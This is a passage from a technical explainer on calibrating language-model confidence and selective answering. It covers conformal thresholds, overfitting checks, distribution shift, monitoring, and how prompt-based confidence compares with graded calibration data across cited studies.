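With ten times as many examples, the range is about a third as wide. As Mouzouni points out, a large test set can't compensate for a small calibration set. It can show precisely that coverage is 84%, but it won't raise that coverage.

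With only 100 examples, the developer can be more certain of reaching the target coverage by using a stricter cut-off. The standard rule for a 90% target uses the 91st of the 100 sorted scores. Using the 96th instead gives coverage of at least 90% in about 98% of calibration sets. The system then has to show larger sets or, when it filters claims, remove more text.

Mouzouni's scores are whole-number ranks, and many questions share the same rank. These ties can raise coverage well above the target. On grade-school math, coverage was 95.6% for a 90% target.

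### Spotting and reducing overfitting

The clearest sign of overfitting is better results on the calibration set than on new answers. Some signs appear earlier, such as corrected scores of exactly 0% or 100%, which usually come from a step with very few answers. A correction curve has probably fit noise if it has many small steps or changes sharply when the developer removes a handful of answers. In fine-tuning, a rising ECE on held-out answers is a warning even if accuracy is improving.

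Resampling can reveal an unstable threshold without any new grades. The developer draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, sets the threshold again, and does this a few hundred times. In the running example with a 20% ceiling, the plug-in rule would select the top two groups in about 70% of the draws, at least three groups in about 20%, and only the top group in about 10%. Coverage would therefore range from 40% to 90% or more, so the developer should not rely on the original coverage of 70%.

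To test a correction, the developer can fit it on 160 answers, measure its error on the other 40, and rotate until every answer has been in the group of 40. If isotonic regression does no better than Platt scaling, Platt scaling is the safer choice because it is simpler. Neither kind of resampling provides a guarantee, because every resample is drawn from the same 200 answers and will lack any kind of error that they lack.

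Making fewer choices with graded answers helps more than any later check. Ungraded answers are enough to reject prompts that give coarse scores and to place candidate thresholds. Five well-spaced thresholds often suffice. When graded answers must serve several purposes, how they are divided matters. For Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA, the SC-LEC researchers kept the total number of grades fixed but moved most of them from the final calibration to the certification step. The share of successful certifications rose from 87% to 100%, and coverage from 34% to 40%.

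The final test set must be untouched and large enough to estimate the error rate precisely. A selective error rate of 16.4% measured on 140 answers has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Narrowing it to 3 points requires about 585 answers, or roughly 840 test questions at 70% coverage. If the developer changes the prompt or threshold after seeing the result, those questions have become calibration data, and the revised system needs a new test set.

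## When real questions differ from the calibration set

Even a large, untouched test set measures the system only on questions like those it contains. If users start asking different ones, a threshold can fail even though the developer never overfitted it. Grading more answers to the old questions reduces overfitting by averaging out chance, but it doesn't show how the system performs on the new ones. A developer with a million graded answers to last year's questions would know last year's error rate almost exactly, but would still have to grade answers to this year's questions to learn the current rate.

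The guarantees in earlier sections assume exchangeability, meaning that calibration questions and later ones could be shuffled together without changing their joint distribution. New customers can break this assumption by asking about new subjects, and experienced customers can break it by asking harder questions. Users also adapt to the system, for example by rewording a question until they get an answer. If each wording of a question that the system should decline has an independent 10% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of three wordings passes is 27%. The system also changes when a provider updates the model or the developer edits the prompt.

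### A 10% average that hides a 40% error rate

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, a tenth of them about law.

| Subject | Answers given | Wrong | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Everything else | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The system meets the 10% ceiling on wrong answers, but for someone who asks only about law, two in five answers are wrong. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only the average over all answers.

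The average error rate also depends on the mix of subjects. If law makes up a share s of the answers, the average is 0.40s + 0.067(1 − s). It rises to 16.7% when law reaches 30% of answers and to 23.3% at 50%, even though the model is no worse at law.

### Separate thresholds for groups

A developer can protect legal users by giving law its own threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, extend this idea to a tree of groups. All questions are at the top, subjects are below them, and each subject divides into difficulty levels. Their method, HG-CRC, works from the smallest groups upward:

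1. Drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration answers, and divide δ among the groups that remain.
2. In each of the smallest groups, find the most permissive threshold whose Clopper-Pearson bound meets the ceiling. Some groups will have none.
3. Set aside the calibration answers that pass these thresholds, and use the leftover ones to set the threshold for the next level up.
4. Compare each new answer with the threshold of its smallest group, then with those of the larger groups. Withhold it if it passes none.

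If there are too few legal answers to certify a threshold for law, the third step pools them with answers from other subjects that also have too few. The guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole, so legal answers could still be wrong 40% of the time. A developer worried about law should withhold legal answers until law has its own certified threshold.

Salem and colleagues tested HG-CRC on 1,172 science questions with a 10% ceiling and δ = 0.05. In each of 500 random splits, they calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The questions had no subject labels, so they grouped them into three difficulty levels based on the model's confidence score.

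| Model | One threshold: coverage, error rate | Splits above 10% | HG-CRC: coverage, error rate | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.9%, 7.0% | 11% | 47.8%, 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5%, 6.7% | 9% | 47.5%, 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4%, 5.4% | 9% | 8.4%, 2.5% | 3% |

The single threshold exceeded the ceiling more often than the promised 5%. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that the rule, like Dong and Shinnou's algorithm, tests many thresholds at the full δ without stopping at the first failure. HG-CRC has the same problem because it divides δ among groups but not among thresholds.

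The single threshold did much worse when the mix of questions changed. The researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard and a sixth easy. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of splits for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, these figures fell to 0%, 0% and 11%. When a different model's scores defined the difficulty levels, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of splits.

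Much of HG-CRC's advantage comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it answered the same share of questions as HG-CRC, it protected the difficulty levels about as well in five of six comparisons. This is unsurprising when the levels come from the same score as the threshold. Separate thresholds should help more when two subjects have similar scores but different accuracy, as in the law example. They also tried MMLU-Pro, a harder test with real subject labels, but Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of its questions wrong and had to withhold every answer.

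Guaranteeing an error rate for more groups leaves fewer graded answers in each. If 200 graded answers cover ten subjects equally and 70% pass the threshold, each subject has 14 answers above it. Certifying an error rate of at most 20% for all ten subjects with δ = 0.10 leaves δ = 0.01 for each. Even if all 14 answers are correct, the upper bound on a subject's error rate is then 28%. Separate thresholds therefore make sense only for the few subjects where errors do the most harm or where accuracy is likely to differ.

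### Failures on unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed how a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions makes a confidence threshold unreliable. They trained BERT, a small language model, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. The model's confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high for its accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right on about 80% of the SQuAD questions but only 45% of the others.

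The researchers then trained a second, simpler model to predict whether each answer was right, using the length of the passage and answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They measured coverage, the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right. Coverage was 48% with BERT's own confidence and 54% with the second model trained only on SQuAD answers. Making the training answers more varied, by replacing half of them with answers from a third dataset, raised coverage to 56%. The gains were larger when the third dataset resembled the unfamiliar one. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed 75% coverage.

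Later studies found similar failures in newer models. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) calibrated conformal sets of possible answers on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested them on another. Across five open models, the sets from an existing method missed the right answer 14.4% of the time on average. Their own score combines agreement among samples with a measure of how much the question reduces uncertainty about the answer at each layer of the model. It lowered the miss rate to 11.9% and the average set size from 2.2 answers to 1.8. They note that a better score does not restore the guarantee.

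A threshold can be too strict as well as too loose. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, using another model to define difficulty, 23.3% of its answers were wrong, despite a 10% ceiling. In a related test, they calibrated on hard questions and tested on easy ones, and the system withheld every answer. With a threshold set on easy questions, it could have answered them all with 0.8% errors.

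Goren and colleagues found a milder effect when they tested their method of making doubtful claims vaguer. They chose thresholds on questions from 38 subject areas and applied them to biographies. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.2, the error rates roughly matched the targets, though less closely than on the original kind of question. Because these are averages, an individual model could have missed its targets by much more.

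### Changed settings and prompts

Calibration can fail when a model's settings change, even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5. Prediction sets calibrated under the same settings contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. When the sets were calibrated under the 11 other combinations of settings, the average was 63.9% and the lowest was 50.8%.

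Failures occurred mainly at low temperatures, which push most of the probability onto the model's first choice, so a right answer ranked second can fall below the old cut-off. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest that developers who can't fix the settings in advance calibrate under each combination of settings and use the cut-off that gives the largest sets. For a system that withholds answers, the closest equivalent is to use the strictest threshold.

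Changing the prompt can cause similar problems. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with an ordinary prompt, then asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the ceiling. Recalibrating with answers to the new prompt lowered it to 6.7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. The original threshold still worked with a third prompt, which used formal academic wording, so a developer can't tell from the size of an edit whether recalibration is needed.

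Most of these measurements come from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The failures may be larger or smaller in the strongest current models. Those models' thresholds also depend on the scores a particular setup produces.

### Reweighting and new grades

If only the mix of questions has changed, the developer can reweight the existing grades. Each calibration answer gets the weight

share of this kind of question now / its share in the calibration set.

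Mouzouni gives the general form of this correction for conformal methods. If law grows from 10% to 30% of the answers given, each legal answer counts 3 times and every other answer 0.78 times. The estimated error rate rises from 10% to 16.7%, so the developer needs to tighten the threshold. Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. With 200 graded answers, 20 of them legal, the estimate is about as precise as one from 138 equally weighted answers.

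Reweighting needs no new grades, but it assumes the model is as accurate on each kind of question as before. It also can't help with a subject missing from the calibration set. The weights can be hard to estimate when nobody has labeled the questions by subject because, as Wang, Kuang and colleagues point out, similar wording is often a poor guide to what makes an answer reliable.

New grades avoid these assumptions. Salem and colleagues compared the options for Llama 3.1 8B, calibrating on MMLU-Pro questions and then moving to the easier science questions. The table shows coverage under a 10% ceiling.

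| Data used to set the threshold | No new grades | 50 new | 100 new | 500 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old grades only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Old grades, reweighted | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| New grades only | 0% | 28% | 56% | 70% |
| Old and new together | 29% | 34% | 36% | 42% |

With 100 new grades, the developer did better by discarding the old ones than by pooling the two sets, because errors on the harder MMLU-Pro questions kept the pooled threshold too strict. For Qwen and Gemma, a threshold set from the old grades alone allowed no answers.

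Mouzouni recommends running an updated model on the same calibration questions, and it is best to do this before the model reaches users. This takes little work when an answer key or unit test does the grading. Otherwise people have to grade every answer that has changed, and the developer has to recompute all the confidence scores. Salem and colleagues recalibrated three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and average error rates stayed below 10% each time, though Gemma's coverage fell from 29% to 6%. The developer should also add recent questions, because a fixed set can't show whether users have changed.

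### A weekly check

Suppose the system should keep its selective error rate at 10%. Each week, the developer randomly samples 100 of the answers the system gave and grades them by the same rules as the calibration set. The developer recalibrates if at least 18 of the 100 are wrong or at least 55 of the latest 400 graded answers are wrong. Under the binomial distribution, the second rule catches smaller increases in the error rate.

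| True error rate | Chance of 18 or more errors in 100 | Chance of 55 or more errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 15% | 24% | 78% |
| 20% | 73% | Over 99% |

If the true error rate is 10%, the weekly rule alone has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The weekly trigger would be 11 errors for a 5% target and 30 for a 20% target.

The same grades can also help identify a subject on which the model makes more errors. If a tenth of the answers concern law, two weeks of grading provide about 20 legal answers. The chance of six or more errors among those 20 is about 1% if the true error rate is 10%, and 87% if it is 40%. If six errors trigger an alarm and the developer tracks ten such subjects, at least one will produce a false alarm in about 11% of two-week periods. The developer should therefore grade more answers on a flagged subject before changing its threshold.

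Grading about 20 withheld answers a week shows whether the threshold has become too strict. The developer can also track coverage, the mix of subjects and the spread of confidence scores every day without grading any answers. These figures can't replace the weekly grades, because a model's confidence scores may be just as high on a new subject that it often gets wrong.

After an alarm, the developer can raise the threshold or send more questions to people while looking for the cause. The new calibration set should be a fresh sample that includes both answers the model gave and answers it withheld. The sample that set off the alarm probably overstates the error rate, since the developer is acting on it because it contained so many errors.

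## Prompt-only methods compared with calibration data

Graded answers take work to collect, and the developer has to collect more whenever the model or its users change. A prompt takes effect immediately and can be used without graded answers. Prompts can make a model's stated confidence much more realistic, but a prompt that helps one model can make another's confidence much less realistic, so the developer still has to grade some answers to check the effect.

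### Five kinds of prompt

| Prompt | What the model has to write | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | An answer and the chance that it is right | 1 |
| Top-k | Its k most likely answers, each with a probability | 1 |
| Self-assessment | An answer, then the chance that it is right in a second round | 2 |
| Permission | An answer, or "I don't know" if it is unsure | 1 |
| Announced payoffs | An answer or "I don't know", after reading how many points each outcome earns | 1 |

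Prompts that ask the model for a percentage, a top-k list of guesses with probabilities, or an assessment of its own answer give the developer a confidence score, but the developer still has to choose a threshold. If the prompt instead permits the model to abstain, or states the payoffs for right and wrong answers, the model itself decides whether to answer.

Top-k prompts are based on the idea from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before judging. The system shows the user only the candidate with the highest probability and uses that probability as the confidence score.

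### The 2023 comparison

In the best-known early test, *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried such prompts on five models, including GPT-4, with 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They also corrected each confidence score with temperature scaling. They split each dataset into five parts, fitted the temperature on one part, tested it on the other four, and averaged the results over the five possible choices of fitting part. Each SciQ temperature therefore came from about 200 graded answers, as many as in the running example.

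The table shows GPT-4's ECE in points, before and after temperature scaling.

| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a probability | 2.4, then 3.8 | 20.1, then 8.4 | 35.0, then 15.6 |
| Two candidates | 2.5, then 3.4 | 14.0, then 4.8 | 31.5, then 11.2 |
| Four candidates | 4.1, then 3.9 | 5.6, then 5.9 | 19.8, then 14.4 |

On SciQ, the four-candidate prompt with no grades had a lower ECE (5.6) than the one-answer prompt with 200 grades (8.4). On TruthfulQA, the one-answer prompt with grades did better, at 15.6 compared with 19.8. GPT-4 was already well calibrated on TriviaQA, where neither asking for more candidates nor using grades helped. On the two harder datasets, SciQ and TruthfulQA, asking for two candidates and fitting a temperature gave the lowest ECE.

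The four-candidate prompt did worse than the one-answer prompt on other measures. After temperature scaling, its Brier score on SciQ was 0.185, against 0.165 for the one-answer prompt (lower is better), and its average accuracy across levels of coverage was slightly lower. Its low ECE therefore doesn't mean that it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Other prompts did worse. Asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence in a second round, instead of with the answer, raised ECE from 23.4 points to 34.0 on SciQ and from 6.8 to 13.1 on TriviaQA. Asking the model to reason step by step did not noticeably improve calibration either.

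Tian and colleagues also had the models choose a phrase from a list ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the share of the model's answers with each phrase that were right. For GPT-4, using the graded answers instead of the survey cut ECE from 14.8 points to 2.8 on SciQ and from 24.1 to 8.2 on TruthfulQA. It made no useful difference on TriviaQA (5.1 and 5.6), because the survey values already fitted well.

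The conversion from grades used four of the five parts, or about 800 SciQ answers. Adjusting the survey values with one temperature, fitted to only about 200 answers, did equally well on SciQ, with an ECE of 2.4. On TruthfulQA, however, the same method had an ECE of 15.1.

### A score for answering or abstaining

Wu and colleagues compared prompts with isotonic regression on newer models. Their measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), is the average mentioned earlier: the points earned under the penalty t / (1 − t), averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. The system answers at every threshold up to the model's stated confidence s, so each answer scores

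- s for a right answer, and
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. The best possible average is 1, and the average would have no lower limit without the researchers' 99.99% cap on confidence. A model maximizes its expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

The next table gives the results on SimpleQA, with corrections fitted to 1,000 graded answers. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the score a model would get if it stated its overall accuracy p for every question. That score is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

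| Model | Share right | One answer | Self-assessment | Three candidates | One answer, isotonic regression | Always stating the share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.0% | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
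| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The three-candidates prompt scored best for every model and removed more than 90% of Llama's loss. Adding a self-assessment to that prompt made the score worse each time. But all five models still scored below zero with the best prompt, so a developer would have done better to withhold every answer than to use the resulting confidence. Isotonic regression raised every model's score to about zero or slightly above. For gpt-oss-120b, even the correction fitted to ten answers scored −0.07, which was better than the best prompt.

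The wording of the top-k prompt explains a small part of its shortfall. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the leading candidate always gets at least 33%, although each of these models was right less than 20% of the time. But Llama would have scored about 0.01 if it had stated 33% every time. It actually scored −0.25, the same as if it had always stated about 69%.

Isotonic regression removed Llama's overconfidence but barely improved how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Giving 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would have scored 0.194. With the correction, Llama scored 0.024, which is within the margin of error of the 0.020 for always stating 19.4%. Changing the prompt did not improve the separation either, as the area under the risk-coverage curve stayed about the same.

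A correction helps more when the raw scores rank answers well. In the running example, the raw confidences have a BAS of 0.361, slightly less than the 0.376 for always stating 73%. Isotonic regression raises the BAS of the raw confidences to 0.434. That figure is somewhat too high because it comes from the same 200 answers used to fit the correction, but it shows that overconfidence can hide a useful ranking.

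On some tasks, there is little for either method to improve. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 3.5 points with the one-answer prompt. Its BAS was 0.70, the same as it would get by always stating 91% confidence.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports another comparison, covering more tasks. It applied isotonic regression to the verbalized confidence of three models on seven datasets. Averaged over the 21 combinations, ECE fell from about 21 points to 4. The correction made calibration worse in only two cases, where the raw ECE was already below 1.5 points.

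### Announcing the payoffs

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks the model to weigh the consequences of answering, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt asks for a confidence score and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstains, it must also give its best guess, which lets the researchers check whether abstaining prevented an error.

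They ran the prompt on 14,267 questions from PopQA, a dataset with many questions about obscure subjects. For comparison, they asked the model for ordinary verbalized confidence and set a threshold so that it answered the same share of questions. Neither method uses calibration data, so the comparison is between letting the model decide whether to answer and using a confidence threshold to decide.

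| Model | Errors with a plain question | Coverage with I-CALM | Errors with I-CALM | Errors with a threshold at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The threshold did better for GPT-5 mini, the payoffs did better for Llama, and the difference for Gemini is within the margin of error. Zong and colleagues report that the payoffs improved "abstention informedness" by an average of 28.7% over the threshold. This measure is the share of errors withheld plus the share of right answers given, minus 1. The average combines a 78% gain for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models, with a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

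Simply permitting models to say "I don't know" had much less predictable effects. With that permission, Gemini answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama answered 0.2%. Asking for a confidence score seems to prevent some of this excess caution. Removing that request from the I-CALM prompt reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 56% to 25%.

No prompt could make up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, 70% to 91% of the answers the three models gave under I-CALM were wrong.

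### Payoffs do not work like a threshold

Under the cost rule, I-CALM's payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining mean that the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 70%. At least 70% of its answers should therefore be right, but 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's were.

The model's answers earned an average of 0.29 points each, less than it would have received for saying "I don't know". Including abstentions, it averaged 0.34 points per question, while a model that never answered would have averaged 0.40.

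Changing the reward for abstaining should move the threshold, but it hardly affected GPT-5 mini's behavior.

| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold that the payoffs imply | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 36.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 37.9% |

More extreme payoffs show the same problem. In a version of the prompt without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, which implies a confidence threshold for answering above 99%. The error rate went from 41.8% to 42.5%. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, a model that maximized its points would never answer, but the published rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions. Mentioning a reward for abstention makes the model more cautious, but changing the size of the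 reward does not reliably control how cautious it becomes.

Other studies also found that models often ignore such instructions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models about increasing penalties for errors, but they kept answering, so their average scores fell well below zero on difficult questions. Telling them to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain changed almost nothing.

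Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt works for some models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt told models to ask for help whenever their confidence fell below a given percentage. The wording used for GPT-4o failed with Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases with the threshold set to 100%. Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions with 13 of them, and the researchers kept the one that made it abstain on every question.

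Even training on such instructions doesn't always help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier method that put a target accuracy in the prompt during training and set the penalty for errors to match it. The trained model's rate of wrong answers stayed largely the same whatever target the prompt gave.

If the developer needs a particular threshold, it is safer to have the model state its confidence as a number and let ordinary software compare that number with the threshold. The model can still misjudge its confidence, but the software will apply the threshold correctly.

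### Adding a certified threshold to a prompt

Zong and colleagues also used graded answers to set a threshold on the confidence their prompts produced. They certified the threshold on 20% of the PopQA questions, or about 2,850, and tested it on the rest. For certification, they used the Clopper-Pearson bound with 101 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance of failure. They applied the threshold to the best guesses as well as to the answers GPT-5 mini gave when it did not abstain.

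| Prompt | Coverage at a 20% error ceiling | Coverage at a 30% error ceiling | Observed error rate at the 30% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers only | 20% | 43% | 24% |
| Points for abstaining added | 25% | 44% | 25% |
| Five principles added (I-CALM) | 16% | 43% | 24% |

No threshold qualified at a 10% ceiling. At 20%, the full I-CALM prompt gave the lowest coverage of the three prompts. At 30%, all three gave almost the same coverage, so their differences in abstention hardly mattered once the graded threshold was used to make the decision.

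The threshold also improves the score under the point values given in the prompt. With I-CALM and the 30% ceiling, the system would score about 0.45 points per question, compared with 0.34 when GPT-5 mini decided whether to answer and 0.40 for never answering. The improvement comes from withholding many of the low-confidence answers that the model gave.

### Combining several prompts with grades

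Xu and colleagues used graded answers to combine five prompts in DirEAG, a method for math questions. The prompts ask the same question but encourage different attitudes, from very cautious to very confident. The system then works in four steps:

1. It corrects each stated confidence with a version of Platt scaling that has a separate shift for each prompt.
2. It adds the corrected confidence to the support for the answer that came with it.
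3. It adds the remaining doubt to the support for an extra option, "none of these answers".
4. It chooses the answer with the most support and applies a final Platt correction to that answer's share of the total.

Suppose three prompts lead to the answer 42, with corrected confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two lead to 40, with 0.5 and 0.4. If all prompts count equally and we ignore some small constants, 42 has support of 2.1, 40 has 0.9 and "none of these" has 2.0. The answer 42 therefore gets 2.1 / 5, or 42%, of the total support. Without "none of these", it would get 70%, even though all five answers could be wrong. In the full method, the graded answers also determine how much each prompt counts.

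The table compares DirEAG with methods that use no grades. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE in points and AUROC. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and GSM-Hard is a more difficult version.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | Mistral 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 75.8%, 21.5, 0.71 | 35.2%, 59.5, 0.67 | 52.6%, 45.1, 0.54 |
| Five candidates in one reply | 58.5%, 30.2, 0.86 | 37.9%, 55.1, 0.72 | 7.3%, 81.8, 0.55 |
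| Five prompts, plain average | 89.9%, 10.5, 0.85 | 45.6%, 13.3, 0.81 | 63.5%, 5.9, 0.85 |
| Five prompts, fixed rule (SteerConf) | 79.3%, 4.7, 0.88 | 38.4%, 10.9, 0.86 | 51.0%, 8.4, 0.85 |
| Five prompts, DirEAG | 89.1%, 2.8, 0.86 | 44.6%, 5.6, 0.84 | 63.1%, 5.9, 0.85 |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from asking the model five times, which needs no grades. The grades mainly improved calibration. Compared with a plain average of the same five confidences, DirEAG cut Qwen's ECE by more than half on both datasets but did not improve Mistral's on GSM8K. DirEAG was slightly less accurate than the plain average in all three cases.

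The top-k prompt, which worked best on SimpleQA, reduced Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.6% to 7.3%, possibly because the model had to list five answers without working through the problem properly. A developer who chose the prompt for its results on factual questions would have made a math product much less accurate.

Graded answers can also go into the prompt. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), the system finds the five graded answers most similar to the new one and shows them to the model before asking how likely the new answer is to be right. The system can then correct the stated confidence with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The developer should fit that correction to answers outside the collection the system searches. Otherwise the system could retrieve the grade of the same answer it is evaluating, and the confidence would look far more reliable than it will be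 on new questions.

### A prompt chosen with grades is also tuned

A developer who tries several prompts on graded questions and keeps the best one is fitting the prompt to those questions. The best choice can depend on the dataset. GPT-4 had its lowest raw ECE on TriviaQA when prompted for one candidate answer, but on SciQ and TruthfulQA when prompted for four. A developer who chose the number of candidates separately for each dataset would be using the grades in the same way as one who fits a temperature.

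*Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) describes RPT, a method that automates this search. One language model repeatedly revises another's prompt, using information about the second model's errors and calibration. RPT also considers calibration when it picks the final prompt. It improved both task performance and calibration more consistently than GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer given the same kind of feedback. The results depended on which model revised the prompts. When GPT-5 mini revised them, adding confidence feedback to GEPA brought no gain on one set of math problems and slightly hurt performance on another task.

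An automatic search can try many prompts, so using separate sets of answers for the threshold and the final test matters even more than when someone chooses a prompt by hand.

Prompts are hard to tell apart with a small calibration set. For GPT-5 mini, the error rates of I-CALM and the threshold differed by 3.2 points, which the researchers could detect because they had more than 14,000 questions. With 200 questions and 56% coverage, each error rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points. A developer with 200 grades should first use ungraded answers to reject prompts that make the model abstain on nearly everything, then compare at most two or three of the rest.

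### Labels, cost, guarantees and change

The strongest reason to start with a prompt is that a new product has no graded answers. On factual questions, a top-k prompt can remove much of a model's overconfidence on the first day. The developer can then do without a calibration set, but still needs a test set to measure how often the system is wrong. Developers shouldn't skip this test, because Llama failed when given permission to abstain and Mistral failed with a top-k prompt.

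Calibration data takes more work at the start than prompt-only methods but less computation later. A correction or threshold adds almost no computation per question, while self-assessment doubles the number of calls and DirEAG's five prompts multiply it by five. For a product that handles a million questions a month, five prompts mean four million additional calls. The developer grades 200 answers once and has to repeat the job only when conditions change. Asking the model for a percentage or a top-k list avoids most of the extra computation because it needs only one call, though a top-k reply is longer.

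A developer needs graded answers to support any promise about a model's error rate. The instruction "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" tells the model what the developer wants, but the results for GPT-5 mini and Gemma show that models can fall far short of following such an instruction. If a contract or regulator requires a ceiling on errors, the developer needs a certified threshold regardless of the prompt.

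A prompt has no fitted numbers that can go out of date, but its effect may disappear when the developer switches models. A fitted correction can fail when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was right on 19% of SimpleQA questions and 84% of MedQA questions. A correction fitted on SimpleQA would lower most of the model's confidence scores to near 19%, which would be about 65 points too low on MedQA, where the model's raw ECE was only 3.6. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that a correction that works when moved from dataset A to dataset B may not work when moved from B to A.

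The published comparisons probably favor calibration data because Tian, Wu, Xu, Zong and their colleagues all fitted their corrections or thresholds to the same kind of questions they tested on. A developer whose calibration set is a recent random sample of real questions can expect similar benefits. If the only graded answers come from a public benchmark or last year's users, the advantage over a good prompt will be smaller and may disappear.
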